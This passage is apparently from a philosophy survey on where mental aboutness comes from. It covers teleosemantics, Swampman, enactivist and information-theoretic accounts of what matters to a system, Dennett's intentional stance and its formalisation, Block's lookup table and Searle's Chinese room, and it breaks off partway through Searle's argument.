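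Stabilisation usually picks out one step in a chain of outcomes. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm helps it survive only because the movement gets it the grape, so getting the grape is the task. If we treat the frog the same way, its task is to get food, and a frog that swallows a pellet has failed. The magnetic bacterium may have no task at all. Shea counts an outcome as a task only if the system produces it in response to different inputs, and he doesn't count 19.5°C and 20.5°C as different inputs to a mechanism that detects a temperature of 20°C. A bacterium that responds only to magnetic fields may not meet this requirement, and if it doesn't, there is no question of what its magnetosome represents.

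Treating learning as a separate source of functions also helps explain how states can be about things that played no part in our evolution. Millikan derives the functions of learned states from the function of the mechanism that did the learning. This works for a baby who learns its father's face, because the face-learning mechanism is for recognising individuals. It works less well for someone who learns the song of a loon, a diving bird, through a general mechanism for finding patterns in sound. The function of that mechanism doesn't determine whether the new state is for tracking loons, one particular loon or a pattern of sound. On Shea's view, the new state's function becomes more specific once the person acts on that state and feedback stabilises her behaviour.

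The account so far does not explain most human thought. Quarks are everywhere, so no ancestor benefited from detecting them in one place rather than another. Dragons do not exist, so they cannot have helped the fear of dragons to spread. Some teleosemanticists restrict their theories to simple states and hope to build the others from them, for example DRAGON from concepts like WINGS and FIRE. Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that few concepts can be built this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls sophisticated concepts the most serious objection to teleosemantics, but adds that no rival naturalistic theory has yet explained them either.

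### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by chance and forming an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks like Davidson, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. But Swampman has no evolutionary history and has learned nothing. If functions come from history, then no part of him has a function and nothing in his head is about anything, so he makes the sounds "I'd like some coffee" without wanting coffee.

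Many people find this incredible. On any view, they have to concede that Swampman can't remember Davidson's childhood or be right that he is on his way home to his wife. But it is still hard to believe that he can't see the tree in front of him.

Dretske tried to weaken the intuition about Swampman by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembles a replica of his old Tercel, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the level in the tank. The gauge isn't broken, because nobody designed it to do anything, but we are tempted to say that it is. Perhaps we make the same mistake about Swampman, because in real life anything so intricately organised does have a history.

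Another reply is that intuitions are irrelevant. People in 1700 would have called any liquid that looked and tasted like water "water", but they would have been wrong if its molecules had been different. Millikan and Neander argue that aboutness could likewise have a hidden nature, in this case a historical one, and that we should judge a theory by how well it explains actual creatures. Biology already classifies some things by their history, such as species. If we classified organs only by what they can do now, Swampman's kidneys would count as kidneys, but the failed kidneys of people on dialysis would not.

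Consciousness remains a difficulty. If Swampman's brain is exactly like Davidson's, it is natural to think that he has the same sensations. If he has a sensation of red, then it seems to him that something is red, and that already looks like a state about something. Dretske accepted the consequence that Swampman isn't conscious, which is at least as hard to believe as the claim it defends, that Swampman's states aren't about anything.

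Shea's account makes the problem smaller. He imagines an earthquake assembling his machine by chance. At first the machine has no successes or failures. If a random event alters *t* so that it heads for a different place, nothing makes this a malfunction rather than a change of destination. After it has recharged a few times, reaching the charger helps to explain why it is still running, and missing the charger counts as failing. By the same reasoning, Swampman would begin to have states with content soon after he began to keep himself alive. He would still have none in his first moments, but that is easier to accept than his never having any.

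### How little is enough?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of what a state is about from the question of whether it is about anything. Critics of teleosemantics complain that the theory counts too many states as being about something. Kim Sterelny objected that, on this theory, an animal's saliva would represent food. Millikan accepts that the magnetic bacteria have aboutness, but only as a limiting case, in the way that zero is a number.

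William Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) is a standard source for a stricter demand, that a state must qualify as a representation by what it does. For example, we can explain why a boiler came on by saying that a metal strip in the thermostat cooled, bent and closed a switch. Someone who adds that the strip represents the cold has to say what this adds to the explanation. In *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, Gualtiero Piccinini considers it uncontroversial among philosophers that representations need a certain functional role. Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget reply that explaining the representations brain science needs is different from explaining the aboutness we notice in our own thoughts, and argue that these representations and this aboutness might not be the same thing.

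In *A Dual Proposal of Minimal Conditions for Intentionality*, Souza Filho turns Ramsey's demand, which he also finds in Tyler Burge and Michael Rescorla, into a test. Calling a state a representation must explain something we couldn't explain otherwise. He first suggests that it explains success. Suppose an animal runs from a predator. We can trace the causes from the light entering its eye to the movement of its legs, but that account would be just as true if the light had come from a stuffed predator, so it doesn't show whether the animal escaped from anything. If we add that the animal represented a predator, we can say that running away succeeded because the representation was true, or achieved nothing because it was false.

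This gives him the *success pattern condition*. A state represents an outside condition only if the system's behaviour is aimed at a result that it reaches when the outside condition holds, and the system produces that behaviour by using the state as a proxy for the outside condition. An eagle's wing does its job when the eagle soars, but it doesn't meet the success pattern condition because the eagle doesn't use the state of its wing as a proxy for anything outside. Using a state as a proxy is close to what the state criterion means by "stands in for", and the result the system pursues is the natural place to look for what matters to the entity.

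Too many simple systems pass this test. When blood becomes too concentrated, the hypothalamus triggers the release of a hormone that makes the kidneys correct it, so the kidneys are using the hormone as a proxy for concentrated blood. The magnetic bacteria also pass, as do paramecia, single-celled organisms that swim away from light. Burge argues that biological function and sensitivity to magnetism already explain everything the bacteria do, so the word "representation" adds nothing. Souza Filho objects that any theory that explains representation in other terms will let us replace the word with those terms, and that this doesn't show the theory is false. But he agrees that these cases are too simple to count as representation, because a single kind of stimulus triggers the state every time.

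He therefore adds the *constancy mechanism condition*. The system must produce the same state whenever the outside feature is present, despite large differences in the stimuli that reach its senses. For example, a grey coffee cup looks uniformly grey even when half of it is in shadow and the two halves send very different light to the eye. Vervets meet the condition because they give eagle alarms for eagles at different distances and angles. He argues that honeybees also meet it, because they recognise a flower as a source of nectar despite changes in its colour and shape. The hormone, the paramecium and the bacteria fail the condition.

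Souza Filho's reason for adding this condition is again explanatory. If many different patterns of light can make an animal flee, a causal explanation will treat each pattern separately. Saying that the animal represents a predator unites them, and lets us explain the cases we have seen, predict what the animal will do when the light is different, and say what it would have done had the predator come from the left. If only one kind of stimulus could make the animal flee, there would be nothing to unite. Even if a causal explanation can unite the cases by saying that all these patterns put the animal into one internal state that makes it run, it leaves out the reason these patterns belong together, which is that they all come from predators.

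It is less clear that constancy should mark a sharp boundary, since senses cope with variation to different degrees. The bacterium that swims towards sugar probably falls below Souza Filho's line if only sugar triggers its internal state. Shea, however, treats *E. coli*'s escape from harmful chemicals as a typical case of a robust outcome that helps an organism persist, which is most of what his account requires. The state criterion is compatible with either verdict, because the bacterium's state could stand in for something that matters to the bacterium and still be too simple to be about that thing.

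Souza Filho deliberately leaves open what makes a result one the organism is pursuing. If any function is enough, some odd results will count. On Shea's account, a rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate its brain's reward centres acquires a new task function, because learning has stabilised the behaviour. But pressing the lever doesn't help keep the rat alive, so we can't tell from this function alone whether the lever matters to the rat in the sense the state criterion requires.

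## Aboutness from need: what matters to a system that must keep going

A bacterium that runs out of food will die, so sugar makes a difference to it, whatever its ancestors did. This suggests that things matter to an entity when they help it continue to exist or threaten its existence, and that its states are about the things it must deal with to keep going. On this view, the lever doesn't matter to the rat. Swampman, however, would have needs from his first moment, because needs don't depend on history.

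### The enactive argument

The best-known version of this view comes from the enactive approach to the mind, which grew out of the neurobiologist Francisco Varela's work. The philosopher Evan Thompson (2011), in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, describes living as "sense-making in precarious conditions". The argument for this has four steps:

1. A living system produces and maintains itself, and ceases to exist if it stops.
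2. Some conditions therefore help it to continue and others hinder it, so conditions can be good or bad for it.
3. A living system regulates what it does according to whether conditions are getting better or worse for it.
4. It therefore responds to conditions as significant, for example to sugar as food.

Varela and Humberto Maturana called self-production "autopoiesis". A cell's network of chemical reactions keeps producing itself and the membrane that holds it together. The cell keeps its pattern while constantly replacing its molecules. The philosopher Hans Jonas called this condition "needful freedom", because a cell not only can exchange its matter for new matter but has to. A soap bubble also has an inside, but it doesn't make its own boundary, and the forces acting on it determine its shape.

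Getting from self-production to good and bad is harder. Dry air bursts soap bubbles, but we don't normally think this is bad for them. Enactivists can answer that a bubble does nothing to keep itself going, so it has nothing to fail at. A sceptic will say that "good for the cell" still means only "helps the cell to continue", and that enactivists need a further argument to show that continuing matters to the cell. Barrett finds that enactivists' use of "value" has remained ambiguous on points like this. The weaker meaning may be enough to explain aboutness, since a theory of misrepresentation needs only a standard of success and failure.

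Varela and Maturana thought that self-production was sufficient for life. But chemists have made small vesicles that produce their own membranes and repair ruptures, yet have no metabolism and cannot adjust to their surroundings. Self-production alone also can't make one condition better than another for a system that survives in both, because the system either produces itself or it doesn't. A bacterium, for example, can live in a weak sugar solution but will swim towards a stronger one. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore added adaptivity, a system's capacity to monitor whether conditions are improving or deteriorating and to regulate itself accordingly.

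Bacteria do this in a simple way. Many of them swim by rotating thin filaments called flagella. When the flagella rotate together, they form a propeller and the cell swims straight; otherwise it tumbles at random. As it moves, the cell registers whether the concentration of sugar is rising or falling. It keeps going while the concentration rises, and if the concentration falls, it tumbles until it happens to point toward more sugar. By repeating this, bacteria can travel long distances to better places. They can detect about fifty chemicals, and they swim away from some of them, such as acids and heavy metals.

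Thompson argues that sucrose is food only in relation to a cell that lives on it, and not because of its molecular structure or the way it binds to the cell's membrane. This would help with the problem of distance. Suppose an experimenter adds a chemical that binds to the same receptors as sucrose but can't feed the cell, and a bacterium swims towards it. If its internal state is about food, and not about whatever binds to its receptors, the bacterium has made a mistake.

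None of this shows that a bacterium feels anything. *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2025) asks whether the enactive view implies that all living things are sentient, and finds a gap between responding differently to good or bad conditions and experiencing them as pleasant or unpleasant. It also finds the case for restricting sentience to animals inconclusive.

### Do bacteria have states with content?

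A bacterium might need sugar and respond to it without having any state that represents that there is sugar ahead. The philosopher Fred Adams argued in 2018 that bacteria and plants have no internal states that are true or false of anything outside them. In *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Sims replies on behalf of biologists and philosophers who start with simple organisms when they study cognition. Both accept that cognition requires aboutness, but Adams thinks it also requires concepts.

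Adams gives the example of a person in a room that is getting warmer. When she senses the rise in temperature, she also senses the rise in the average kinetic energy of the air molecules, because they are the same thing. But she can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking about molecules. Thoughts can therefore distinguish what the senses do not, as with Hesperus and Phosphorus, and Adams holds that a state must have content that can make such distinctions to be cognitive. In his view, a bacterium's behaviour is a hardwired response to information. He doesn't mind biologists talking about bacterial cognition as a figure of speech, but he thinks it does harm if they mean it literally.

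One of Sims's replies is that cognitive scientists study some abilities that can be explained without mentioning concepts. A standard topic is how a baseball outfielder catches a fly ball, which he can do by running so that its position in his field of view stays steady. Adams could say that cognitive scientists also study things that aren't cognition, but he would then need a way to identify those things without assuming his own criterion. Sims's point about the word "cognition" is fair, but it doesn't show that bacteria have states with content.

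Sims proposes that aboutness comes in degrees, roughly measured by how far into the future a state is directed. At the weak end, an organism has come, through evolution or learning, to treat one condition as a sign of another that usually follows, and it prepares for the second even though doing so puts it at some disadvantage. Some strains of wild yeast, for example, prefer glucose to galactose. As glucose declines, they start making what they need to digest galactose, up to 3.8 hours before the glucose runs out. Sims argues that the yeast's internal state stands in for something absent, a shortage that hasn't happened yet. A reflex wouldn't qualify, because it responds to something already present. Swimming up a sugar gradient is a less clear case, since rising sugar is usually a sign of more sugar ahead.

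Sims also explains how the yeast can be wrong. If a small dip in glucose sets off the preparations while glucose is still plentiful, the yeast wastes resources. He says that at this level, a state is accurate under the same conditions in which it helps the organism adapt successfully. This seems to be the weakest part of his account, since an inaccurate state can also help the organism. Suppose that the glucose doesn't run out, but so much galactose arrives that the preparations help anyway. The yeast was wrong about the glucose but benefits from the mistake. Sims could reply that the state's content was only that galactose would be worth digesting, which was true. But if he always adjusts the content this way, his account rules out useful mistakes, which people make all the time. For this reason, Burge insists that the conditions for a perception to be accurate are not the conditions for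 the organism to survive.

Adams and Sims can agree about what yeast do and that yeast have no concepts, but they disagree about whether a state has any content if it can go wrong only by being bad for the organism.

### Measuring the information a system needs

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, mathematically define semantic information as the part of a system's information about its surroundings that causally contributes to the system's continued existence. The definition applies to any physical system and depends on how the system behaves now rather than on how it came about.

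They begin with a *viability function*, a number for the degree to which the system still exists at some later time τ. Their own choice is negative entropy:

$$V(p_{X_\tau})=\sum_{x_\tau}p(x_\tau)\log_2 p(x_\tau)$$

where *X* is the state of the system. The value is high when the system is likely to be in one of only a few states. The reason for this choice is that very few arrangements of matter are alive. On one estimate, only about one in 2^46,000,000 of the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium is a living *E. coli*, so if a system could be in almost any state, it is almost certainly dead. The converse doesn't hold, since a system can have low entropy without being alive. A more direct choice would be the probability that the system is in a viable state, but this requires knowing which states are viable.

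Next, they imagine scrambling the correlation between the system and its surroundings, *Y*, at the start. A full scramble replaces the joint distribution *p*(*x*₀, *y*₀) with *p*(*x*₀)*p*(*y*₀), as if someone had moved each organism to surroundings picked at random. The value of the information is the viability that this would cost:

$$\Delta V=V(p_{X_\tau})-V(\hat p^{\,\text{full}}_{X_\tau})$$

Birds that have hidden food for the winter would be more likely to die if someone moved them to random places, because they would no longer know where any food was. Swapping rocks between fields would hardly change how many crumble to dust within a year.

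To find out which information makes the difference, they also consider partial scrambles. A function φ sorts the possible surroundings into groups, and the scramble removes any information the system has about differences within a group:

$$\hat p^{\,\phi}(x_0\mid y_0)=p(x_0\mid\phi(y_0))$$

The amount of semantic information is the least information that a scramble can leave in place without changing viability:

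$$\mathcal S=\min_{\phi}\,I_{\hat p^{\phi}}(X_0;Y_0)\quad\text{such that}\quad V(\hat p^{\,\phi}_{X_\tau})=V(p_{X_\tau})$$

After the scramble that achieves this minimum, the content of a state is the probability of each possible condition of the surroundings, given that state.

Suppose an organism has stored two bits, one for whether food is to the left or right and one for whether the nearby rocks are red or grey. All four combinations are equally likely, and the colour of the rocks has no effect on anything. The organism goes to the side where its stored bit places the food, and lives only if it finds food there. A living organism is in one of 4 states (one for each combination of stored bits), while the remains of a dead one could be in any of 1,024.

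| Information left after scrambling | Bits | Chance of survival | Viability (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and colour | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Food only | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Colour only | 1 | 0.5 | −7 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 | −7 |

With its stored information intact, the organism always survives and has an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. When all of that information is scrambled, it dies half the time. Its entropy is then 7 bits: 1 bit for whether it is alive, plus half of the 2 bits it has when alive and half of the 10 bits it has when dead. The information therefore adds 5 bits of viability. Scrambling only the colour doesn't reduce viability, so only 1 of the 2 stored bits is semantic information. The content of the state "left, red" is that food is certainly to the left and that the rocks are equally likely to be red or grey.

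Kolchinsky and Wolpert ran a similar calculation for a simulated agent in the middle of a row of five locations, one of which holds food. The agent knows exactly where the food is, which takes 2.32 bits, but only 1.37 of these are semantic. If the food is in any of the three middle locations, the agent is close enough to eat it straight away, so it doesn't need to tell those three apart.

These examples involve information the system has at the start. A bacterium gets its information as it swims, so the method for cases like this is to scramble the continuing influence of the surroundings on the system's next state instead.

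### Distance and error

The definition handles the problem of distance better than simple correlation does. Suppose the organism can't detect food directly, but stores which side a scent comes from. The food is on that side 90% of the time. The organism then has 1 bit of information about the scent but only 0.53 bits about the food, so on a theory that goes by the strongest correlation, its state would be about the scent. If we scramble the correlation so that the organism still picks the correct side 90% of the time but its mistakes no longer depend on the scent, it survives exactly as often as before. So it needs only the 0.53 bits, and that information is about the food. On this definition, then, a frog's state would be about food, as Millikan thinks, rather than small dark moving things. The definition also avoids the symmetry of mutual information, because a sugar solution doesn't need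 information about bacteria to continue existing.

Error is harder to account for with this definition. In the scent example, the content of the stored "left" is that food is to the left with probability 0.9 and to the right with probability 0.1. This content allows for food on the right, so the definition doesn't make the state false if the food turns out to be there. This is similar to the "fire or toast" problem.

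Kolchinsky and Wolpert instead say that a system misrepresents the world when its information has negative value. Their example is a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it. Similarly, if the organism in the table always went to the side opposite the one it had stored, it would always die, and scrambling its information would raise its viability from −10 to −7. But that organism's information about the food is perfectly accurate, and it dies because it responds to the information in the wrong way. Ordinary mistakes involve inaccurate information, but they occur in organisms whose information is useful overall.

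### A flame and a bee

A candle flame keeps itself going. Its heat melts wax, the wick draws the wax up, and the wax vaporises and burns, which produces more heat. If any of this stops, the flame goes out. So if flames don't have states about wax, being precarious and self-sustaining isn't enough for aboutness. Requiring adaptivity as well excludes the flame, which does nothing to get more wax or to save what is left.

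Kolchinsky and Wolpert's treatment of hurricanes suggests that their measure also excludes a candle flame. A hurricane lasts only while heat flows from a warm ocean to cold air. But if someone moved hurricanes to other places with warm oceans and cold air, they would be in much the same condition an hour later, so the information they carry about their surroundings has little value. Similarly, someone could swap flames between identical candles without putting any of them out.

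But this result depends on which surroundings one includes. Suppose that half of the rooms in a building have candles, all of them lit. Flames and wax are then perfectly correlated across the rooms. A full scramble puts half of the flames in rooms without wax, where they go out. If viability is the chance that a room has a flame an hour later, it falls from one half to one quarter, so the flame seems to have semantic information about wax. The paper acknowledges that the scientist has to choose the range of surroundings, the timescale, the viability function and the system's boundary. It suggests making some of these choices objectively, by picking whichever maximises semantic information, but for the flame that would favour including the rooms without candles.

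Honeybees are a problem for any theory of aboutness based on an individual's own survival. A worker that stings a bear usually dies, because her barbed sting stays in the bear's skin and tears out of her body. Suppose an intruder triggers an internal state of alarm that makes her attack. If we scrambled the correlation between alarm and intruders, she would attack fewer bears and live longer. Her information therefore has negative value to her, and by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's standard she misrepresents the world, even though a bear is present.

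One could treat the colony as the system that has to keep going. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *Enactive Approach*, explain that enactivists first thought of autonomy as a generalisation of self-production, which may allow colonies to count as autonomous. The bee's information would then have positive value, but the state is in the bee and the need belongs to the colony. If a state in one thing can get its content from the needs of another, it is unclear whether an entity's states have to be about what matters to that entity. Accounts based on selection history don't have this problem, because a trait can spread by helping the relatives of the animal that has it.

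### Distant galaxies

An amateur astronomer believes the Andromeda galaxy is a spiral. Scrambling her information about Andromeda wouldn't shorten her life, so none of it is semantic information in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's sense. But her belief is obviously about Andromeda. If a professional astronomer needed to be right about the galaxy to keep her job and eat, the same belief would carry semantic information, and it is hard to see why a salary should make that difference.

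Sims accepts that thoughts at the strong end of his continuum needn't serve survival directly. For example, people plan for what will happen after they die. Someone in Edinburgh, where there are no black widow spiders, may believe that these spiders are poisonous, which could help her if she visits Los Angeles next year. Sims thinks the capacity for such thoughts evolved from simpler kinds of anticipation and still depends on them.

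This may explain why people can think about galaxies, but it doesn't explain why a particular thought is about Andromeda and not another galaxy. Need might therefore explain why an organism has states with content at all, while something else determines what that content is.

### A machine that guards its battery

Suppose a robot monitors its charge, learns where the chargers are and drives to one before its battery runs out. If we define viability as the chance that the robot will still be working tomorrow, its map carries semantic information about the chargers, just as a bird's memory does about hidden food.

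If viability is negative entropy, the result is different. A robot with a flat battery will stay in much the same condition for years and work again when someone charges it, whereas a starved bacterium breaks down. This contrast seems to capture part of what enactivists mean by precariousness, though it isn't perfect, since some bacteria form spores that can survive for years without food.

Sims discusses a robot cell that engineers have programmed to avoid temperatures at which its motor fails. He denies that its states have even weak aboutness, because it could keep its temperature right while running out of power. In an organism, he argues, the whole is at stake, because metabolism produces every part and damage to one part tends to affect the others. An *E. coli* with disabled flagella can't reach food, and then the whole cell suffers. A robot that guards its battery partly escapes this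 objection, since all of its electrical parts need power, but it doesn't produce or repair those parts. Sims suspects that an artificial agent would need something like metabolism, but he leaves the argument for future work.

*Regulatory Intentionality in Artificial Systems* (2025) rejects this requirement and bases aboutness on feedback. A system must maintain its own organisation, correct its errors through feedback, and have variables whose stability counts as success for it. It must also respond suitably in varied circumstances, change through learning, and have a wide enough range of responses for the disturbances it faces. A thermostat doesn't meet these last requirements, but a sufficiently versatile version of the robot might meet them all. However, the paper mostly claims only "quasi-intentionality", meaning that such systems behave as if they had states about something. It suggests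 in places that this could amount to a minimal form of genuine aboutness, but it doesn't explain how feedback would make the aboutness genuine.

It is also unclear whether the variable that the robot keeps stable matters to the robot or only to the engineers who chose it. The engineers could have used the same kind of feedback to make a robot that drains its battery as fast as possible, and that robot could run again whenever someone recharged it. A bacterium that sought out starvation would die if it succeeded.

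## Interpreters, makers and conscious subjects as sources of aboutness

The engineers who built the robot can say what its map is about, and so can anyone who has watched it drive to a charger. On one view, a system has states with content if treating it as having them is a good way to predict its behavior. On a rival view, interpreters and makers can only pass on content that they already have, and content originally comes from conscious experience.

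### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what it is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designers meant it to. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but they would need some physics to predict what it would do if someone had filled it with liquid helium. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

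The rule for attributing beliefs resembles the state criterion. We should credit a system with the truths that are relevant to its interests and available to it through experience. Someone in a crowded room could easily work out the ratio of people in glasses to people in trousers, but she normally has no belief about it, because it doesn't matter to her. False beliefs need a special explanation, usually one that involves true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool may rightly believe that he seems to see one.

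Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs, and that it believes whatever the most predictive interpretation attributes to it. One objection is that everything would then count as having beliefs. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett replies that we learn nothing from this, since we already knew that the lectern wouldn't move and chose the belief and the desire to fit. We would likewise learn nothing by attributing beliefs and desires to a footprint.

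We might say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, but it has no concept of heat or rooms. An engineer could connect the same mechanism to other equipment to control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. So perhaps it believes only that something is too F, where F is some unspecified property, and its state is about a particular boiler only because wires connect it to that boiler.

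Suppose engineers now give the thermostat a camera that can pick out shivering people, a microphone so people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. It also chooses its own fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to find another job the same machine could do, and it would now detect being moved to a water tank. Eventually the only interpretation practically possible is that its states are about heat and this room. Dennett thinks the machine never suddenly acquires real representations along the way, and that people differ from the simple thermostat only in degree, though the difference is vast.

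*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, defends the intentional stance with a *unity condition*. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and probably no single physiological explanation covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food unites them. A simple thermostat seems to fail this condition, because a single mechanism explains why its switch closes every time.

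### Why the patterns are not just useful fictions

Beliefs might still be a useful fiction for people who can't do the physics. To test this, Dennett develops an objection from Robert Nozick about Martians who can predict every movement of a human body from physics alone. When they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, they predict exactly how his fingers and vocal cords will move. But they miss the objective fact that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market.

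The Martians would also find human predictions baffling. Suppose a woman's husband tells her over the phone that he is bringing his boss to dinner within the hour, and she asks him to buy wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating the whole journey, including every collision the driver avoids.

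In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that, in general, a pattern in some data is real if the data has a description shorter than a list of every item, even if no one has found that description. He illustrates this with pictures made of 900 black and white dots, in which random errors partly obscure a row of black bars. A list of all the dots takes 900 bits. If 1% of the dots are wrong, an efficient code needs about 73 bits to identify them, plus a few more to describe the bars. If 25% are wrong, it needs about 730, which is still a saving. If half are wrong, it needs all 900, so there is no pattern left.

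Describing something in terms of beliefs and desires can save far more work. In John Conway's Game of Life, each square on a grid is on or off, and one simple rule determines its next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. In principle, one could build a general-purpose computer out of these squares and run a chess program on it. One could then predict the grid by applying the rule to trillions of squares for hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out White's best move and assuming the program will play it. The second method is far quicker but riskier, since the program may play badly and stray squares may break the machine.

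Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. If one uses a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a complicated pattern with few, both can make money by betting on what comes next. So two interpretations of a person might be equally good, with no fact about which is right. Dennett accepts this but thinks it hardly ever matters for something as complex as a human being.

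Fodor holds that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain as well as to patterns in behaviour. Dennett expects some version of this to be true, but he treats it as a separate empirical claim that his own view doesn't need. This makes his view easier to defend as an account of aboutness, but harder to combine with the idea that beliefs and intentions cause behaviour, because it is hard to see how a pattern in someone's behaviour could cause that behaviour.

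### Attributing goals and beliefs mathematically

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, turn part of this into mathematics. They describe a system only by its *policy* π, which gives the probability of each action after any history of actions and sensor readings. An interpreter attributes to it a *teleo-environment* ε, which is an imagined world together with a goal. This world responds to the system's actions with new sensor readings and with a signal, which the system can't see, that says whether it has just succeeded. The attribution fits if no other policy would have a better chance of succeeding at least once in that world:

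$$P(\text{success}\mid\pi,\varepsilon)\ \ge\ P(\text{success}\mid\pi',\varepsilon)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi'$$

The imagined world represents what the system supposedly believes, and it need not resemble the actual one.

Suppose a thermostat turns the boiler on whenever it reads "cold" and off whenever it reads "warm". This policy might be optimal for a world in which boilers heat rooms and success means keeping the room comfortable. But it is also optimal for a world in which the thermostat succeeds whatever it does, because every policy is equally good there. Any system can be interpreted as acting optimally in a world of this second kind, so everything has at least a trivial interpretation.

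One could require that the system's policy be the *only* optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system can meet this requirement if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic system, we can imagine a world in which any departure from what it does makes success permanently impossible. A random policy can't be the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do just as well. The requirement clearly doesn't separate things with beliefs from things without them, since a lectern that always stays put meets it and a machine that tosses coins doesn't.

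The result changes if we compare a system only with others that have the same limitations. Suppose a driver has to leave the road at the second exit, but she can't tell the exits apart or remember whether she has passed one. If she always turns off, or never does, she will fail. If she tosses a coin at each exit, she succeeds a quarter of the time, and no other policy without memory does as well.

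The beliefs we attribute to a system can also stay coherent over time, but the natural way to update them is to apply Bayes' rule and also assume that the system has not yet succeeded. Suppose that only the first success counts, and that a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step. If it succeeds, it ends up where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, it ends up where it needs action B. It can't tell where it is, but it should choose B because a second success would not count. It therefore acts as if it were sure that it had failed. We can avoid the extra assumption by redefining the goal so that success can happen only once, which shows how much the beliefs we attribute depend on how we describe the goal.

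McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet say which attributions are better than others. It also can't distinguish believing that there are seven biscuits in a jar from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, and it would need to draw such distinctions to capture Ava's beliefs about Hesperus. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether behaviour could even in principle separate agents from non-agents in the way that some earlier work assumes. Dennett's test requires an interpretation to be useful as well as consistent, so none of this refutes him. But it does show that his test depends almost entirely on usefulness, which nobody has yet built into the mathematics.

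### A giant lookup table

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a machine that behaves like a person but has nothing like a person's mind. A huge team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as somebody's Aunt Bertha would. The list is finite because a person can type only so much in an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and repeats the process.

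The machine talks as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He argues that a similar table could control a whole robot, since senses with limited precision can receive only finitely many sequences of stimuli in a given time.

Block was attacking behavioural definitions of intelligence, but his example is equally a problem for Dennett. From the intentional stance, we would credit the machine with all of Aunt Bertha's beliefs. Yet when it types that her sister lives in Leeds, it has only found a line in a list. If it has no belief about the sister, being predictable from the intentional stance isn't enough for having beliefs.

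A natural reply is that nobody could ever build the table. Even if the judge made only 30 remarks, each chosen from 1,000 options, there would be 10⁹⁰ possible conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett similarly argues that brains must use compact, general principles of representation, because a system's complexity explodes as it gains abilities. So anything real that talks like Aunt Bertha almost certainly doesn't work like the table. Behaviour is therefore good evidence of beliefs, but this doesn't save the claim that being predictable is all there is to having them.

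Denying that the table is intelligent doesn't imply that all minds must work like ours. Block is willing to call Martians intelligent even if their psychology is very different, because he needs to exclude only one way of producing behaviour. He compares the table to a two-way radio because both give sensible replies that someone else thought of, although the table's programmers thought of theirs in advance.

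### Original, derived and "as if" aboutness

The table's sentences do have content, but they get it from the programmers and everyone else who speaks the language. Searle uses thirst to distinguish three cases. A thirsty person wants water, whatever anyone else thinks. The French sentence "J'ai soif" means that the speaker is thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way. A gardener may call a lawn thirsty, but the lawn doesn't want anything. The person has original aboutness (Searle calls it "intrinsic"), and the sentence has derived aboutness. The lawn only behaves in some respects *as if* it had a desire, and Searle doesn't count "as if" aboutness as a kind of aboutness.

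A thermostat has both lesser kinds of aboutness. The number on its dial is about the temperature because people made the scale and read it, but the thermostat only behaves as if it wanted the room to be warmer. Searle argues that if behaving as if one had aboutness were enough, water flowing downhill would be trying to reach the bottom. Dennett can give the same answer he gave about the lectern, but his own examples weaken it. An electrician once told him that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground and that one can trick it into taking a worse one. Dennett says that the strategy of attributing wants works a little even in such cases.

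### The Chinese room

Searle's best-known argument, from 1980, is directed at the idea that running the right program is enough for understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, he looks up the shapes in the rulebook, and he passes back other shapes that happen to be excellent answers. The rulebook can be as sophisticated as one likes, so this isn't just Block's table again. In *Minds, Brains and Science*, Searle uses the example to support the third premise of an argument:

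1. A program consists entirely of rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. Minds have contents.
3. Handling symbols by their form is not sufficient for having contents.
4. So running a program is not by itself sufficient for having a mind.

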